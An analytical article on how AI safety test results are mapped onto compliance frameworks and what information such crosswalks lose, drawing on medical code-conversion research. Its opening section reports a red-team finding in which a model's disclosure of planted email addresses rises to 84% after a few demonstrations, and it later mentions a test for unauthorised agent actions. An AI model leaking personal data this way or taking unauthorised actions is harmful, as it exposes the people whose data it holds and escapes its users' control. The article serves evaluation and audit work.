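# What is lost when AI safety tests are mapped onto control frameworks

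## Safety tests, risk categories, controls and the tables that link them

A crosswalk is a table that links entries in one classification or framework to entries in another. Companies and auditors who work on AI use crosswalks so that a model test, or a requirement already met under one standard, also counts as evidence under a second standard or a law.

Getting from a safety test to a compliance statement usually takes four steps. Someone tests a model and files the result under a risk category. A table links that category to a requirement in a standard or law, and the company cites the requirement in its compliance statement. Each step involves a judgement that a customer or regulator who reads only the final statement does not see.

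### From a test to a statement of compliance

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) follows one risk, the leaking of personal data, through nearly the whole chain, from a test of a language model to the documents that name the risk or require companies to control it. The paper comes from Eticas, a company that audits AI systems.

The chain starts with a safety test, a procedure that measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. The test can be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a red-team exercise (in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour) or a simulated task. In the Eticas case, the test came from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark for language models, and the model was GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The testers placed email addresses in the model's input text and counted how often it disclosed them.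 The disclosure rate was 0% with no example to imitate, 51% after one demonstration of a model disclosing personal data, and 84% after three. The average of these rates, 45%, would hide the most useful finding, which is that the model withholds the addresses from an attacker who makes little effort but often discloses them after a single demonstration.

The next step is to assign the result to a category in a risk taxonomy, which is a list of named categories of harm or dangerous ability used to sort tests or incidents. Eticas, using its own taxonomy, filed the result under "PII leakage" (PII is personally identifiable information). It could have used someone else's, since at least 74 AI risk taxonomies exist, and they are organized differently. IBM's follows the stages of a system's life, while a Chinese one sorts by the source of the risk. A taxonomy can also change between versions. Eticas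 used version 2.0.0 of its list for the assessment, and by version 3.0.0 it had broadened the category and renamed it "sensitive information leakage".

Eticas also turns the rate into a grade at this stage, using thresholds that Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe as a first calibration. The 84% rate falls in the worst severity band, and the worst band sets the grade, so the model gets an E on a scale from A to E. The thresholds depend on what data the model leaks. The worst band starts at 60% for data that a user has just typed in, but at 30% for data memorised in training, because the people concerned had no way of knowing about the exposure.

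The third step joins the category to a control. A control is a requirement that an organisation or system do something or have some property, stated in a standard, framework or law, and a control framework is an organised set of controls. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, contains a control with the number A.6 and the title "Prevent PII leakage". Eticas links its category to A.6 as an exact match. It also links the category to six other documents, among them the EU AI Act, where it records a "narrow" match to a passage about attacks on confidentiality. (Labels like "exact" and "narrow" make these typed relationships, that is, links that record how two entries relate. Many crosswalks have none.)

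That leaves the statement of compliance. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that one risk, mapped once, "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level". The qualifier "at the conceptual level" is important. By the paper's classification, only two of the seven documents, AIUC-1 and the EU AI Act, belong to its compliance tier, and four are research catalogues or vocabularies, which impose no obligations. The link from the category to control A.6 would also be the same if the model had leaked nothing. The test is relevant to A.6, but it shows that the model fails to prevent PII leakage. A company that wrote "A.6: tested" in a report would describe the link correctly but omit the result.

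### Three frameworks that recur

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, released its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in January 2023 for voluntary use. The framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each divided into categories and subcategories. The subcategories describe outcomes. The outcome in Measure 2.7, for example, is that an organisation has evaluated and documented the security and resilience of its AI system, and the organisation chooses which tests to use. NIST announces on its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, that it is revising version 1.0. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, so some of the entries that today's crosswalks link to may soon change.

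Readers looking for these documents may also encounter a change in terminology. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in documents other than statutes, but leaves the legal definition unchanged. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) has since adopted the new term but still lists the framework under its old name.

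ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls under nine objectives in the standard's main annex. Accredited bodies can certify an organisation against the standard, typically for three years with a check every year. The certificate covers the organisation and its processes, not any particular model, and a benchmark score is at most one of many records an auditor might look at.

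The EU AI Act is a law whose duties depend on an AI system's intended purpose and on whether a party develops the system (the provider), uses it (the deployer), imports it or distributes it. It bans some uses outright. For high-risk uses such as credit scoring, it requires, among other things, risk management, governance of the training data, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have separate duties. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that these providers can sign and follow to show that they meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the models that pose the greatest risks. It calls for evaluations of the model itself, so this is probably where European law comes closest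 to safety tests.

Dhiman points out that, because of these differences, a company can satisfy an organisation-wide control on data management and still have to produce the specific record on training data that the Act requires for one high-risk system.

### Why people build crosswalks

A company that sells AI products on both sides of the Atlantic may have to deal with all three frameworks. Dhiman describes a company where the security team pursues the ISO certificate, the engineers adopt NIST's framework and the lawyers read the Act, so it ends up with separate inventories, risk registers and monitoring reports about the same systems. With a crosswalk, the company can collect the evidence once. Dhiman gives the example of software that decides which medical scans a radiologist should see first. Its clinical validation, robustness tests and security work can form one set of evidence, linked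 to an article of the EU AI Act, two of the characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's framework and several ISO controls.

People in cybersecurity wanted tables linking one standard to another before AI governance existed. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) lists the questions they bring to such tables. They want to know whether conforming to one standard helps with another, what the first leaves out, and which other requirements a company has covered by carrying out one kind of assessment. The paper adds that linking requirements written in ordinary language always takes a human reader, because they rarely match the way software settings do.

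The frameworks overlap in ways that a mapping can use. West, Hubbard and Friedman, of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, compared several frameworks, including NIST's, ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's AI Verify, and found significant common ground in how they approach risk. Dhiman, who is mostly critical of control-level crosswalks, also finds that the three frameworks all address risk management, documentation and human oversight throughout a system's life.

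Governments, industry groups and companies have responded to the demand for these tables. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists more than ten tables and related documents, including one from Microsoft for ISO/IEC 42001. NIST checks that each table represents NIST's framework accurately, but warns that a listing is not an endorsement and does not imply that either document fully covers the other. Software makers also build the links into their products. Promptfoo, a tool for testing language model applications, offers ready-made sets of tests organised under the labels of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. The number of tests to map will probably grow. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports on a draft NIST method that would help organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on standard ones, and no one will have mapped these new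 evaluations in advance.

### Four patterns of links

Between any two lists, an entry can find its counterpart in four basic ways.

- One-to-one: a single entry on one side corresponds to a single entry on the other. Eticas's "PII leakage" and AIUC-1's "Prevent PII leakage" are as clean a case as one could hope for.
- One-to-many: one source entry has several targets, and nothing in the source settles which of them applies. In the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 that NIST hosts, Measure 2.7, on security and resilience, links to seven ISO entries, which range from data for developing the system to the roles and responsibilities of staff.
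- Many-to-one: several source entries share one target. Five entries from the govern and map functions in the same crosswalk lead to the ISO clause on competence. One of them concerns training for staff and partners, another the range of skills in the team that studies a system's context, and a third the proficiency of the people who operate it.
- No match: an entry has no counterpart. Measure 2.12 concerns the environmental impact of training and managing AI models. Promptfoo's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, a page that assigns the tool's tests to NIST's measures, has no test for it, since sending prompts to a model reveals nothing about the electricity that went into it.

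The table is ambiguous when read from the competence clause back to NIST's framework. The clause links to five entries, and the table doesn't show which of them a given training record supports.

The tables also differ in the size of their entries. INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025), by a US standards committee, maps whole functions, and its row for "govern" alone leads to ten clauses and sub-clauses of an ISO guide to AI risk management. A single test can also be linked to many entries. Promptfoo assigns its test for "excessive agency", which checks whether a system takes actions that nobody authorised, to thirteen of NIST's measures. These include the measures on feedback from users and on consulting the people whom a system affects, and it is hard to see how the test could inform either.

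Readers cannot judge the quality of the links from their pattern alone, because a one-to-one link can be wrong and all seven links from a single entry can be defensible.

### What a mapping keeps, and what rests on it

A test or control can lose some of its meaning when someone maps it onto another list. For example, NIST's Measure 2.8 is about risks to transparency and accountability, but Promptfoo's page describes Measure 2.8 as an evaluation of privacy and data protection and places three tests of access control under it. A company that ran those tests would learn something about who can reach which data, but very little about transparency.

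Based on its mapping, Promptfoo tells users that one configuration "tests your AI system against all NIST AI RMF measurement criteria". Further down the same page, it names three measures, including environmental impact, that need something beyond automated testing. A careful user will read both passages, but a customer who receives only the resulting report may see only the first claim. Whether this causes harm depends on what the customer, an auditor or a court does with the report.

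Very few people have measured such errors for AI. But for decades, hospitals have converted diagnosis codes from one edition of a classification to the next, and statistical offices have done the same with industry and occupation codes. Researchers in those fields have often coded the same records under both editions, which lets them count how many records a conversion table puts in the wrong category.

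## How a mapping loses information, and how to measure the loss

A reader can work out some of a crosswalk's losses from the pattern of its links alone, before anyone has coded any records twice. These losses are easiest to see when the crosswalk is written as a matrix, with a row for each source entry, a column for each target entry, and in each cell the share of the source entry that goes to that target.

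### A crosswalk as a matrix

The matrix below is invented. Its rows are four risk categories from an imaginary safety test, and its columns are three imaginary controls.

| Risk category | Personal data | Trade secrets | Harmful language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Threats | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Insults | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flattery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each category's count by the shares in its row, then adding up each column, gives the count for each control. The data leakage count splits between two controls because its row has two cells above zero. The counts for threats and insults merge because they share a column. The flattery count drops out because its row contains only zeros.

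Suppose the test has 400 prompts on data leakage with 20 failures, 100 on threats with 30 failures, 900 on insults with 9 failures, and 200 on flattery with 60 failures. The model fails 119 of the 1,600 prompts, or 7.4%. The converted results contain 59 failures in 1,400 prompts, or 4.2%. The rate falls only because the conversion drops the flattery row, which can happen without anyone trying to hide anything.

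*Crossmaps* (Huang, 2026) develops the matrix view for official statistics, where the entries are industries or occupations and the quantities are output or numbers of workers. Huang requires every source entry to have at least one link and the shares in every row to sum to one, so that the total going in equals the total coming out. The flattery row breaks both rules. Huang points out that ordinary database software raises no error in such a case. When it joins the data to the table of links, it leaves out any entry that has no match.

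The matrix also shows why a table that maps A to B can't simply be read backward to map B to A. If we reverse the links above, the harmful-language control points to both threats and insults with a weight of one each, so its row sums to two instead of one. Someone has to supply new shares, and these depend on the data. Threats make up 10% of the prompts under the harmful-language control, for example, but 77% of the failures (30 of 39). *The information loss of a stochastic map* (Fullwood and Parzygnat, 2021) uses Bayes' rule as the general formula for reversing a mapping. The backward share is the forward share times how common the source entry is, divided by how common the target entry is. A crosswalk that records only links contains none of these numbers, which is why it looks equally valid in both directions.

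### What splitting and merging do to a failure rate

In the data-leakage row, the model fails on 20 of 400 prompts, a rate of 5%. Suppose 200 of the prompts concern personal data and 200 concern trade secrets, but the results file holds only the totals. All 20 failures could be among the personal-data prompts, which would make the failure rate 10% for the personal-data control and 0% for the trade-secrets control, or the reverse. From the totals, we know only that each control's failure rate is between 0% and 10% and that the two rates add up to 10%.

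More generally, suppose a test has N prompts and F failures, and n of the prompts belong to a given control. The number of failures in that control is at most the smaller of F and n, and at least the larger of F − (N − n) and zero. A control with 50 of the 400 prompts could have a failure rate as high as 40%. If the model never fails, every control has a failure rate of 0%, however the prompts are divided.

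The 20 failures may well fall mostly under one control. People write separate controls for personal data and trade secrets because they think the two differ, and a model that its developer has trained hard on one may fail mostly on the other. If the failures were divided at random, the split would usually be fairly even, with each control's failure rate between 3% and 7% about 19 times in 20.

The example also assumes that each prompt belongs to exactly one control. If every prompt were equally relevant to both controls, the 5% rate would hold for both and the link would lose no information. Such overlap is probably common in compliance work, where one document can be evidence for several requirements. A plain link doesn't show whether the controls share prompts or divide them.

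Merging loses a different kind of information, the failure rate of each category. The model fails on 30 of the 100 prompts about threats (30%) and on 9 of the 900 about insults (1%). The combined control has 39 failures in 1,000 prompts, or 3.9%, and a reader who sees only that rate has no reason to suspect the 30% rate on threats. The merged rate also depends on how many prompts of each kind the tester wrote. With 500 of each and the same failure rates, it would be 15.5%. Even a reader who knows that the categories had 100 and 900 prompts can conclude from the 3.9% only that the rate for threats is between 0% and 39%.

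Both problems go away if the tester keeps each prompt's result and topic. When that isn't possible, the tester can convert the number of failures and the number of prompts separately, then divide, because a simple average of the rates would ignore differences in category size.

### Weights are assumptions

An analyst who needs a single number for each control has to choose how to divide the 20 failures. Huang's main point is that this choice turns the conversion into imputation, because the converted figure is an estimate of what people would have recorded if they had used the target classification from the start. Suppose a new survey includes data scientists, but an older one has only statisticians and computer programmers. Moving half of the data scientists to each older occupation is a claim that half would have called themselves statisticians and half programmers. Splitting the leakage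 failures evenly is likewise a claim that the model is equally bad at protecting personal data and trade secrets.

Such claims are often hard to find. Huang mentions a study of robots and the Danish labour market whose author built a conversion between two editions of the occupation codes but explained it in detail only in a separate note on a personal website. Some software picks a target automatically. For example, one package for converting trade and industry codes returns the first match by default.

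Huang's case study shows how to recover a mapping's weights when they aren't written in the code. In 1990 Romania reported a single output figure for two classes of industry, 1531 and 1532. Researchers who later used the data wrote a script to divide such figures. Huang ran the script on a version of the data in which every reported value was 1,000, and it gave 500 to each class. The weight of 0.5 doesn't appear in the code because the script computes an average over the classes in a group. For a more complicated script, Huang suggests setting a single source entry to 1 and all the others to 0, seeing where the 1 ends up, and repeating this for each entry. The same method should work on compliance software, where one would enter a single test result and see which controls the software marks as covered.

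Once the weights are in a table, anyone can check that each row sums to one and that every source entry has a link. Comparing totals before and after a conversion is a weaker check, because many wrong weights also preserve the total. Huang also suggests rerunning an analysis with other reasonable weights to see whether its conclusions change. In the leakage example, letting the weights on the failures vary freely again produces the range from 0% to 10%.

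The analyst must also decide how to handle missing data. If one of two merged industries has no figure, the total can be treated as unknown, or the missing figure can be counted as zero. For a safety test, counting it as zero would usually be a mistake, because an untested category may still have failures. A control that covers one tested and one untested category has been only partly tested.

With Huang's framework, one can check whether a conversion is complete and adds up, but not whether the weights are right. The framework also applies only to divisible quantities, such as numbers of prompts or failures. It doesn't apply to a written policy, because assigning 0.3 of a policy to a control makes no sense.

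### Measuring ambiguity in bits

The bounds above describe one test result. To compare whole tables, researchers have used Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The toss of a fair coin has one bit of uncertainty. If a source entry has k equally likely targets, its ambiguity is log₂ k bits, which is 0 for one target, 1 for two and 3 for eight. If the targets aren't equally likely, the ambiguity is lower, because guessing the likeliest target is right more often. The ambiguity is then the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all targets, where p is the probability of each target. For two targets at 90% and 10%, this comes to 0.47 bits.

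In *Leveraging Shannon Entropy to Validate the Transition between ICD-10 and ICD-11*, Chen, Zhang and Zhu (2018) applied the measure to hospital data to see how well records coded under the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) would convert to the eleventh. The code I25.1 has two possible targets in the official conversion table, so its ambiguity is at most one bit. Among 377,589 records, 86.21% had an ambiguity of half a bit or less, which they count as precise mapping. They put the remainder at 17.79%, which can't be right, since the two figures add up to 104%. They assigned probabilities to the possible targets equally, by the similarity of the codes' titles, and at random. The 86.21% stayed the same each time, presumably because most of these records had only one possible target, which has a probability of 1 under any method.

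*Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system* (Niyirora, 2021) measured both directions of the tables that US hospitals had for their 2015 switch from the ninth to the tenth edition. The figures below treat each possible target as equally likely.

| Conversion | Source codes | Mean ambiguity (bits) | Highest ambiguity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, ninth to tenth edition | 14,567 | 0.33 | 9.06 |
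| Diagnoses, tenth to ninth edition | 69,823 | 0.12 | 3.58 |
| Procedures, ninth to tenth edition | 3,672 | 2.74 | 10.22 |
| Procedures, tenth to ninth edition | 71,924 | 0.13 | 3.46 |

For procedures, ambiguity depends heavily on the direction of the mapping. A typical old procedure code has six or seven possible replacements and the worst has about 1,200, whereas at least three quarters of the new codes lead back to a single old one. For diagnoses, at least three quarters of the codes have a single target in both directions, and a small minority accounts for all of the ambiguity. Some new codes lead back to more than one old code, so the old edition contained some distinctions that the new one lacks, even though the new one has many times more codes. In some areas, such as pregnancy and childbirth, the mapping is ambiguous in both directions.

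Niyirora left codes with no match out of these averages. Losing an entry entirely is worse than matching it ambiguously, but it doesn't raise the mean.

Counting targets can also misstate the ambiguity when a source entry needs several targets at once. Niyirora's 2020 preprint of the same paper works through the old procedure code 00.52, for implanting or replacing an electrode in a vein of the heart. The table has eight rows for this code, which would give 3 bits if each row were a separate answer. But only three of the rows are codes that can stand alone. The other five are two codes for inserting a device and three for removing one, which must be used in pairs, one of each kind. The six possible pairs and the three single codes make nine valid answers, or 3.17 bits. The difference is small here, but for another operation, the removal of the pelvic organs, sixteen target codes make up only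 two valid answers, so the ambiguity is one bit rather than four.

In the crosswalk between NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, Measure 2.7 has seven targets. If exactly one applies in a given case and all are equally likely, the ambiguity is 2.8 bits. If all seven apply together, it is zero. If any combination might apply, there are 127 possible answers, and the ambiguity can reach almost 7 bits. The table shows the same seven links in all three cases, so log₂ k can be too high or too low when targets combine. A reader can correct it only if the table also has rules for combining targets, as the hospital tables do.

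Merging needs another measure, because each merged entry has only one target and so has an ambiguity of zero. In *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011) define the loss as the entropy of the source entries minus the entropy of the target entries. Merging two equally common entries loses one bit. If one of the two never occurs, merging them loses nothing, because every record must have come from the other. Baez and colleagues prove that, apart from the choice of unit, this is the only measure of loss that meets three conditions. The losses from successive merges must add up. If one of two conversions is chosen at random, the loss must be the average of their losses, weighted by their probabilities. A slight change in a conversion must change the loss only slightly.

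By this measure, merging threats and insults in the invented example loses 0.47 bits per prompt, less than half the loss from merging two equally large categories. Yet the merger hides a 30% failure rate. Entropy measures how hard it is to guess which category a prompt came from, not how badly the model did in that category.

Fullwood and Parzygnat extend the measure to tables that split entries, and their version distinguishes ambiguity about the target from loss of information about the source. If an entry splits evenly into two targets that no other entry shares, there is one bit of ambiguity about the target, but no information about the source is lost because either target identifies it. Merging entries into one target does lose information about the source, even though each entry's target is certain.

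They also show that losses need not add up over a chain of conversions that includes splits. In the Romanian data, for example, the script divided the figure equally between classes 1531 and 1532, then added both classes back together into the broader industry group 153, so the arbitrary division had no effect on the group's final figure. Similarly, dividing failures arbitrarily between two controls does no harm in a report that gives only a total for both. Fullwood and Parzygnat prove that the losses do add up if one can always work out the middle step from the start and the end of the chain.

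None of these figures is an error rate, since a table that links every entry to a single wrong target has an ambiguity of zero. Niyirora didn't test whether the codes with high entropy were the ones that hospitals got wrong, and recommends checking medical records to find out. The measure is probably most useful for deciding which links people should review first. Niyirora advises weighting it by how often each code occurs, so that a hospital that never transplants hearts doesn't spend time reviewing heart transplant codes.

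### What each type of link lets a reader conclude

For controls, which one can't divide into numerical shares, the main alternative to weights is to record how two entries relate. The guide by Scarfone and colleagues, which NIST uses for its own cybersecurity and privacy mappings, offers four styles:

- A concept crosswalk records that two entries are related and nothing else.
- A supportive mapping records that one entry helps to achieve another. It can add that the first is an example of how to achieve the second, an integral part of it, or something that has to come before it.
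- A set-theory mapping compares the contents of two entries. One is a subset or a superset of the other, or they are equal, or they intersect, or they have nothing in common.
- A structural mapping records which entries sit under which in a document's own hierarchy. It doesn't show whether achieving the parent requires the child.

A set-theory link also needs a rationale, which is the basis for comparing the two entries. The mapper compares their wording for a syntactic rationale, their meaning for a semantic one, and the results of carrying them out for a functional one.

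The relationship between two entries can depend on the rationale used to compare them. Scarfone and colleagues compare entry PR.AC-1 in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework with entry PR.AC-P1 in its Privacy Framework. Both call for managing identities and credentials in nearly identical wording, but the first refers to authorised users and the second to authorised individuals. Under a syntactic rationale, the entries intersect because each contains a word the other lacks. Under a semantic rationale, they are equal if "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in their respective documents, but the first is a subset of the second if users are only some of the individuals. NIST's published mapping lists the entries as "equal" with a semantic rationale. Without the rationale, a reader who sees "equal" can't tell whether someone compared the entries' meanings or only their wording.

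The next table shows what follows from each type of link if we treat a control as a set of conditions that must all be true. The first six rows assume that the mapper compared meanings or results, not just wording.

| Link | If a company meets A, does it meet B? | If it fails A, does it fail B? |
|---|---|---|
| A equals B | Yes | Yes |
| A is a subset of B | In part | Yes |
| A is a superset of B | Yes | Unknown |
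| A intersects with B | In part, but the link doesn't show which part | Unknown |
| A has no relationship to B | Unknown | Unknown |
| A is related to B, type not recorded | Unknown | Unknown |
| A supports B, as an example | In whole or in part | Unknown, since there are other ways to achieve B |
| A supports B, as an integral part | At least in part | Yes |
| A supports B, by preceding it | Unknown | Yes, since B has to wait for A |
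| A is supported by B, with no further detail | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row is the easiest to misread. Under the guide's definition, B supports A if it can help to achieve A "in whole or in part", alone or together with other things. So "A is supported by B" does not mean that B is enough to achieve A. Suppose a control requires a company to prevent its model from leaking personal data, and the linked test looks for email addresses the tester has placed in the prompt. The test supports the control, but a model could get a perfect score and still leak personal data it memorised in training. The test also doesn't measure what the company does after a leak.

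Most links from safety tests to controls will be of this supportive kind. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set-theory style for similar sets of entries, such as two versions of one standard, but a test and a requirement are different sorts of thing. One of their examples of the supportive style is a software developer who links test results for a cryptographic module to the requirements of a federal standard. If most test-to-control links are supportive, few can justify the word "meets", however carefully they are drawn.

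Even a correct relationship type doesn't show how much two entries share. Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024), in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*, describe the NIST programme that collects such mappings, and note that a subset can make up most of the larger entry or only a small part of it. The programme lets mappers score the strength of a link, but the score is optional and subjective, and the programme prescribes no method for calculating it.

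Two entries can also be related even if the mapping doesn't link them. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to record only the strongest direct relationships, because a table with every tenuous link would be useless. That advice is sensible for a guide to further reading, but an auditor who treats every blank cell as a gap will sometimes report a false gap, where a control looks unsupported although relevant evidence exists.

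Some typed links come instead from SKOS, a vocabulary for linking subject headings and other lists of concepts. Its link types include exact, close, broader and narrower matches, and *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings*, a common format for exchanging mappings, recommends the same types. The *SKOS Reference*, published by the web standards consortium W3C, defines an exact match as a high degree of confidence that two concepts are interchangeable across a wide range of "information retrieval applications". This is a claim about search, that someone looking for one term will be happy with documents filed under the other. When a crosswalk from risks to controls labels a link "exact", a reader needs to know whether the label means this or something stronger.

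### Joining one table to another

Companies often have no table that directly maps one document they care about to another. If one table maps A to B and another maps B to C, they can join the two into an indirect crosswalk from A to C. NIST's online catalogue has a tool that does this, using a NIST publication as the middle document.

With overlaps, the join can fail completely. Suppose control A requires logging and access rights, control B requires access rights and encryption, and control C requires encryption and the safe disposal of old equipment. A overlaps with B on access rights, and B overlaps with C on encryption, but A and C have nothing in common. Overlap therefore does not always carry over from one link to the next. A company that meets only A and relies on the joined table would claim false coverage of C, having done nothing C requires.

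Two overlaps in a row rule out no relationship between A and C. With other contents, C could equal A, contain it, lie inside it or overlap with it, and both recorded links would still be "intersects with".

Equal, subset and superset links carry over through a chain of mappings. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. If everything in A is in B, and everything in B is in C, then everything in A is in C, and the same reasoning applies in reverse to supersets. "Integral to" links also carry over, because a company that can't achieve B without A, and can't achieve C without B, can't achieve C without A.

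Linking A to C through B can also fail when the direction changes halfway. If A and C are both subsets of a broad entry B, they may have nothing in common, just as logging and staff training can both fall under governance. If B is a narrow entry inside both A and C, they share at least the contents of B. A detailed document is therefore a much safer middle step than a broad one. This is a problem for AI because most people would pick NIST's framework as the middle document, and its functions and outcomes are broad.

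The proof for equal and subset links assumes that both tables use the same rationale. Suppose A and B use the same words, including "personal data", but their documents define that term differently. A mapper could correctly record A and B as equal on a syntactic rationale. If B and C mean the same thing in different words, another mapper could correctly record them as equal on a semantic rationale. Joining the tables would then show A and C as equal, although they share neither wording nor meaning. The two tables must also have the same purpose. Scarfone and colleagues warn readers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C, and refer them to the notes on each mapping's purpose and assumptions.

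Keller and colleagues warn that the joined links produced by NIST's own tool are neither verified nor authoritative, and that implementing one entry doesn't necessarily mean implementing the other, even if the relationship is "equal". They recommend the tool for finding passages worth comparing. It is useful for that because checking four candidate passages is much quicker than reading a whole standard.

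W3C builds a similar caution into SKOS. If A is an exact match for B, and B is an exact match for C, then A is an exact match for C, but this doesn't hold for close matches. A close match followed by a broader match doesn't establish a broader match either. These limits are meant to avoid "compound errors" when people combine mappings across more than two lists, according to the SKOS definition of a close match reproduced on the *skos:closeMatch* page of Statens vegvesen, Norway's public roads administration.

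The matrix version has the same weakness. Huang joins two conversions by multiplying their matrices. Suppose half of A's 100 prompts go to B, and half of everything in B goes to C. Multiplying the two shares gives a quarter, so 25 of A's prompts should end up in C. But this assumes that B's contents divide in the same way wherever they came from. If B also holds 50 prompts from another source, and only those belong in C, the true number is zero. If only A's prompts belong in C, it is 50. The product can therefore be wrong even when both tables are accurate. Researchers have measured how often this happens with medical codes.

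Biologists have gone furthest in making such joins safe, because they have to reconcile classifications of the same organisms made decades apart. *Reasoning over Taxonomic Change* (Franz, Chen and colleagues, 2014) aligned six classifications of a group of weevils, published between 1936 and 2013. Experts supplied 75 links between 54 groups, using the same five set relations as NIST. An expert who couldn't decide could write "equal or subset" instead of picking one. The software *Euler/X* (2014) then derived the other relations that followed from these links. It also detected links that contradicted one another, and cases where the links allowed more than one alignment.

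Franz and colleagues also have a way of handling overlaps that writers of AI crosswalks could copy. When two groups overlap, they separately label the part only in the first, the part only in the second, and the part common to both. In the example of the three controls, the part common to A and B would be access rights, and the part common to B and C would be encryption. Anyone joining the two tables would then see that the link from A to C is empty.

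## What studies of medical conversion tables found

On 1 October 2015, US doctors and hospitals switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, the American versions of the ninth and tenth editions of the ICD. Insurers use these codes to decide what to pay, and researchers use them to find patients, so anyone with older data needed a way to convert codes between editions. Two federal agencies, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had prepared the General Equivalence Mappings, the conversion tables that Niyirora measured.

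### Two files that don't mirror each other

The mappings for diagnoses come as two files. The forward file lists possible new codes for each old code, and the backward file lists possible old codes for each new one. In an example from the US health department, HHS, the old code 250.40, for type 2 diabetes with kidney complications, maps to three new codes: diabetic nephropathy, diabetic chronic kidney disease and other kidney complications. Only the last of these maps back to 250.40 alone. The other two are more specific, and each requires a second old code to express its full meaning.

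CMS's user guide to the files, *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2015), says "GEMs are not crosswalks". CMS objects to the word because it suggests that each code has a single translation that is the same in both directions. The files list every plausible translation, and users have to choose the one that suits their purpose. Someone who has only a few records to convert and can see the patients' charts should look up the right codes directly instead of using the files.

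Each row has flags that show whether the match is approximate, whether the source code has no match, and whether several target codes must be used together. The approximate flag is on for most entries, sometimes even when the two titles are the same. This often happens with "other" codes, whose meaning depends on which other codes exist. For example, the new edition has separate codes for two kinds of urogenital yeast infection, so its code for "other" such infections covers less than the old one did. A risk taxonomy with a category for "other harms" would have the same problem whenever someone added a category.

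The two editions also sort some conditions by different criteria. The old codes for spotting in pregnancy record the episode of care, such as whether the woman gave birth during it, while the new ones record the trimester. Neither set is simply more detailed than the other. Knowing that a woman gave birth doesn't show which trimester the spotting happened in.

An analyst who has only old codes sometimes has to invent the missing detail. The old code for the traumatic loss of both feet doesn't record whether each amputation was partial or complete. The new edition requires that detail for each foot, which gives four possible pairs of codes. CMS suggests choosing a rule, such as always using the codes for partial amputation, and documenting it. That would make the conversion consistent, but the converted data would show no complete amputations.

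### Codes as a network

In *The discriminatory cost of ICD-10-CM transition between clinical specialties* (2013), Boyd, Li and colleagues combined the two files into a network. Every code is a point, and every row is an arrow from a source code to a target. Starting from each old code, they followed the arrows to the new codes and back again, and sorted the resulting shapes into five patterns:

- Identity: one old code and one new code lead only to each other. Salmonella meningitis is an example.
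- Class-to-subclass: one old code divides into several new ones.
- Subclass-to-class: several old codes merge into one new code.
- No mapping: the code has no counterpart. The old code for a keyhole operation that the surgeon had to convert to open surgery is one of these.
- Convoluted: the arrows tangle, because codes on both sides share targets or because an arrow in one direction has no arrow back.

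They found that 36% of the old diagnosis codes were in convoluted mappings, ranging from 5% for blood diseases to 60% for obstetrics and injuries. They also examined 24,008 emergency department visits and found that diagnoses with convoluted mappings accounted for 27% of the costs. A later study of emergency medicine, *The complexity and challenges of the international classification*, found that 27% of 1,830 codes were in convoluted mappings.

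Boyd, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Metrics and tools for consistent cohort discovery and financial analyses*, repeated the analysis starting from the new codes, and the results looked much worse.

| Pattern, starting from the new code | New codes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 4,127 | 6% |
| Class-to-subclass | 536 | 1% |
| Subclass-to-class | 7,478 | 11% |
| Convoluted | 57,013 | 82% |
| No mapping | 669 | 1% |

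The 82% is consistent with Niyirora's finding that diagnoses are less ambiguous in this direction, because the two studies measured different things. For example, the new code D24.9, for a benign tumour of an unspecified breast, has only one target, the old code for a benign breast tumour, so its ambiguity is zero. Boyd and colleagues class it as convoluted because the forward file maps that old code only to D24.1, the new code for the right breast. A D24.9 record converted to the old code and back would therefore specify the right breast, though no doctor had recorded which breast was affected.

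Much of the 82% probably comes from the way CMS designed the files. The forward file contains only 24% of the new codes, so no old code maps to the other 76%, even when the new code maps clearly to an old one. This is harmless for someone who only wants to convert new records into old codes, but it matters more to a researcher who uses the files to search. The backward file contains 70% of the old codes. A researcher who uses it to find earlier patients from the new asthma codes will miss three old codes for chronic obstructive asthma, an omission that would be a false gap in a compliance table.

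Operations and other procedures have their own codes and their own pair of conversion files. Boyd, Li and colleagues, in *ICD-10 procedure codes produce transition challenges*, sorted all 3,878 old procedure codes and found that 55% were convoluted, 40% were simple and 5% had no match. One convoluted example is the old code for an upper digestive tract endoscopy with a biopsy. Twenty new codes map back to it, but it maps forward to only six of them, and one of those six also maps to and from a separate old code for a biopsy of the oesophagus.

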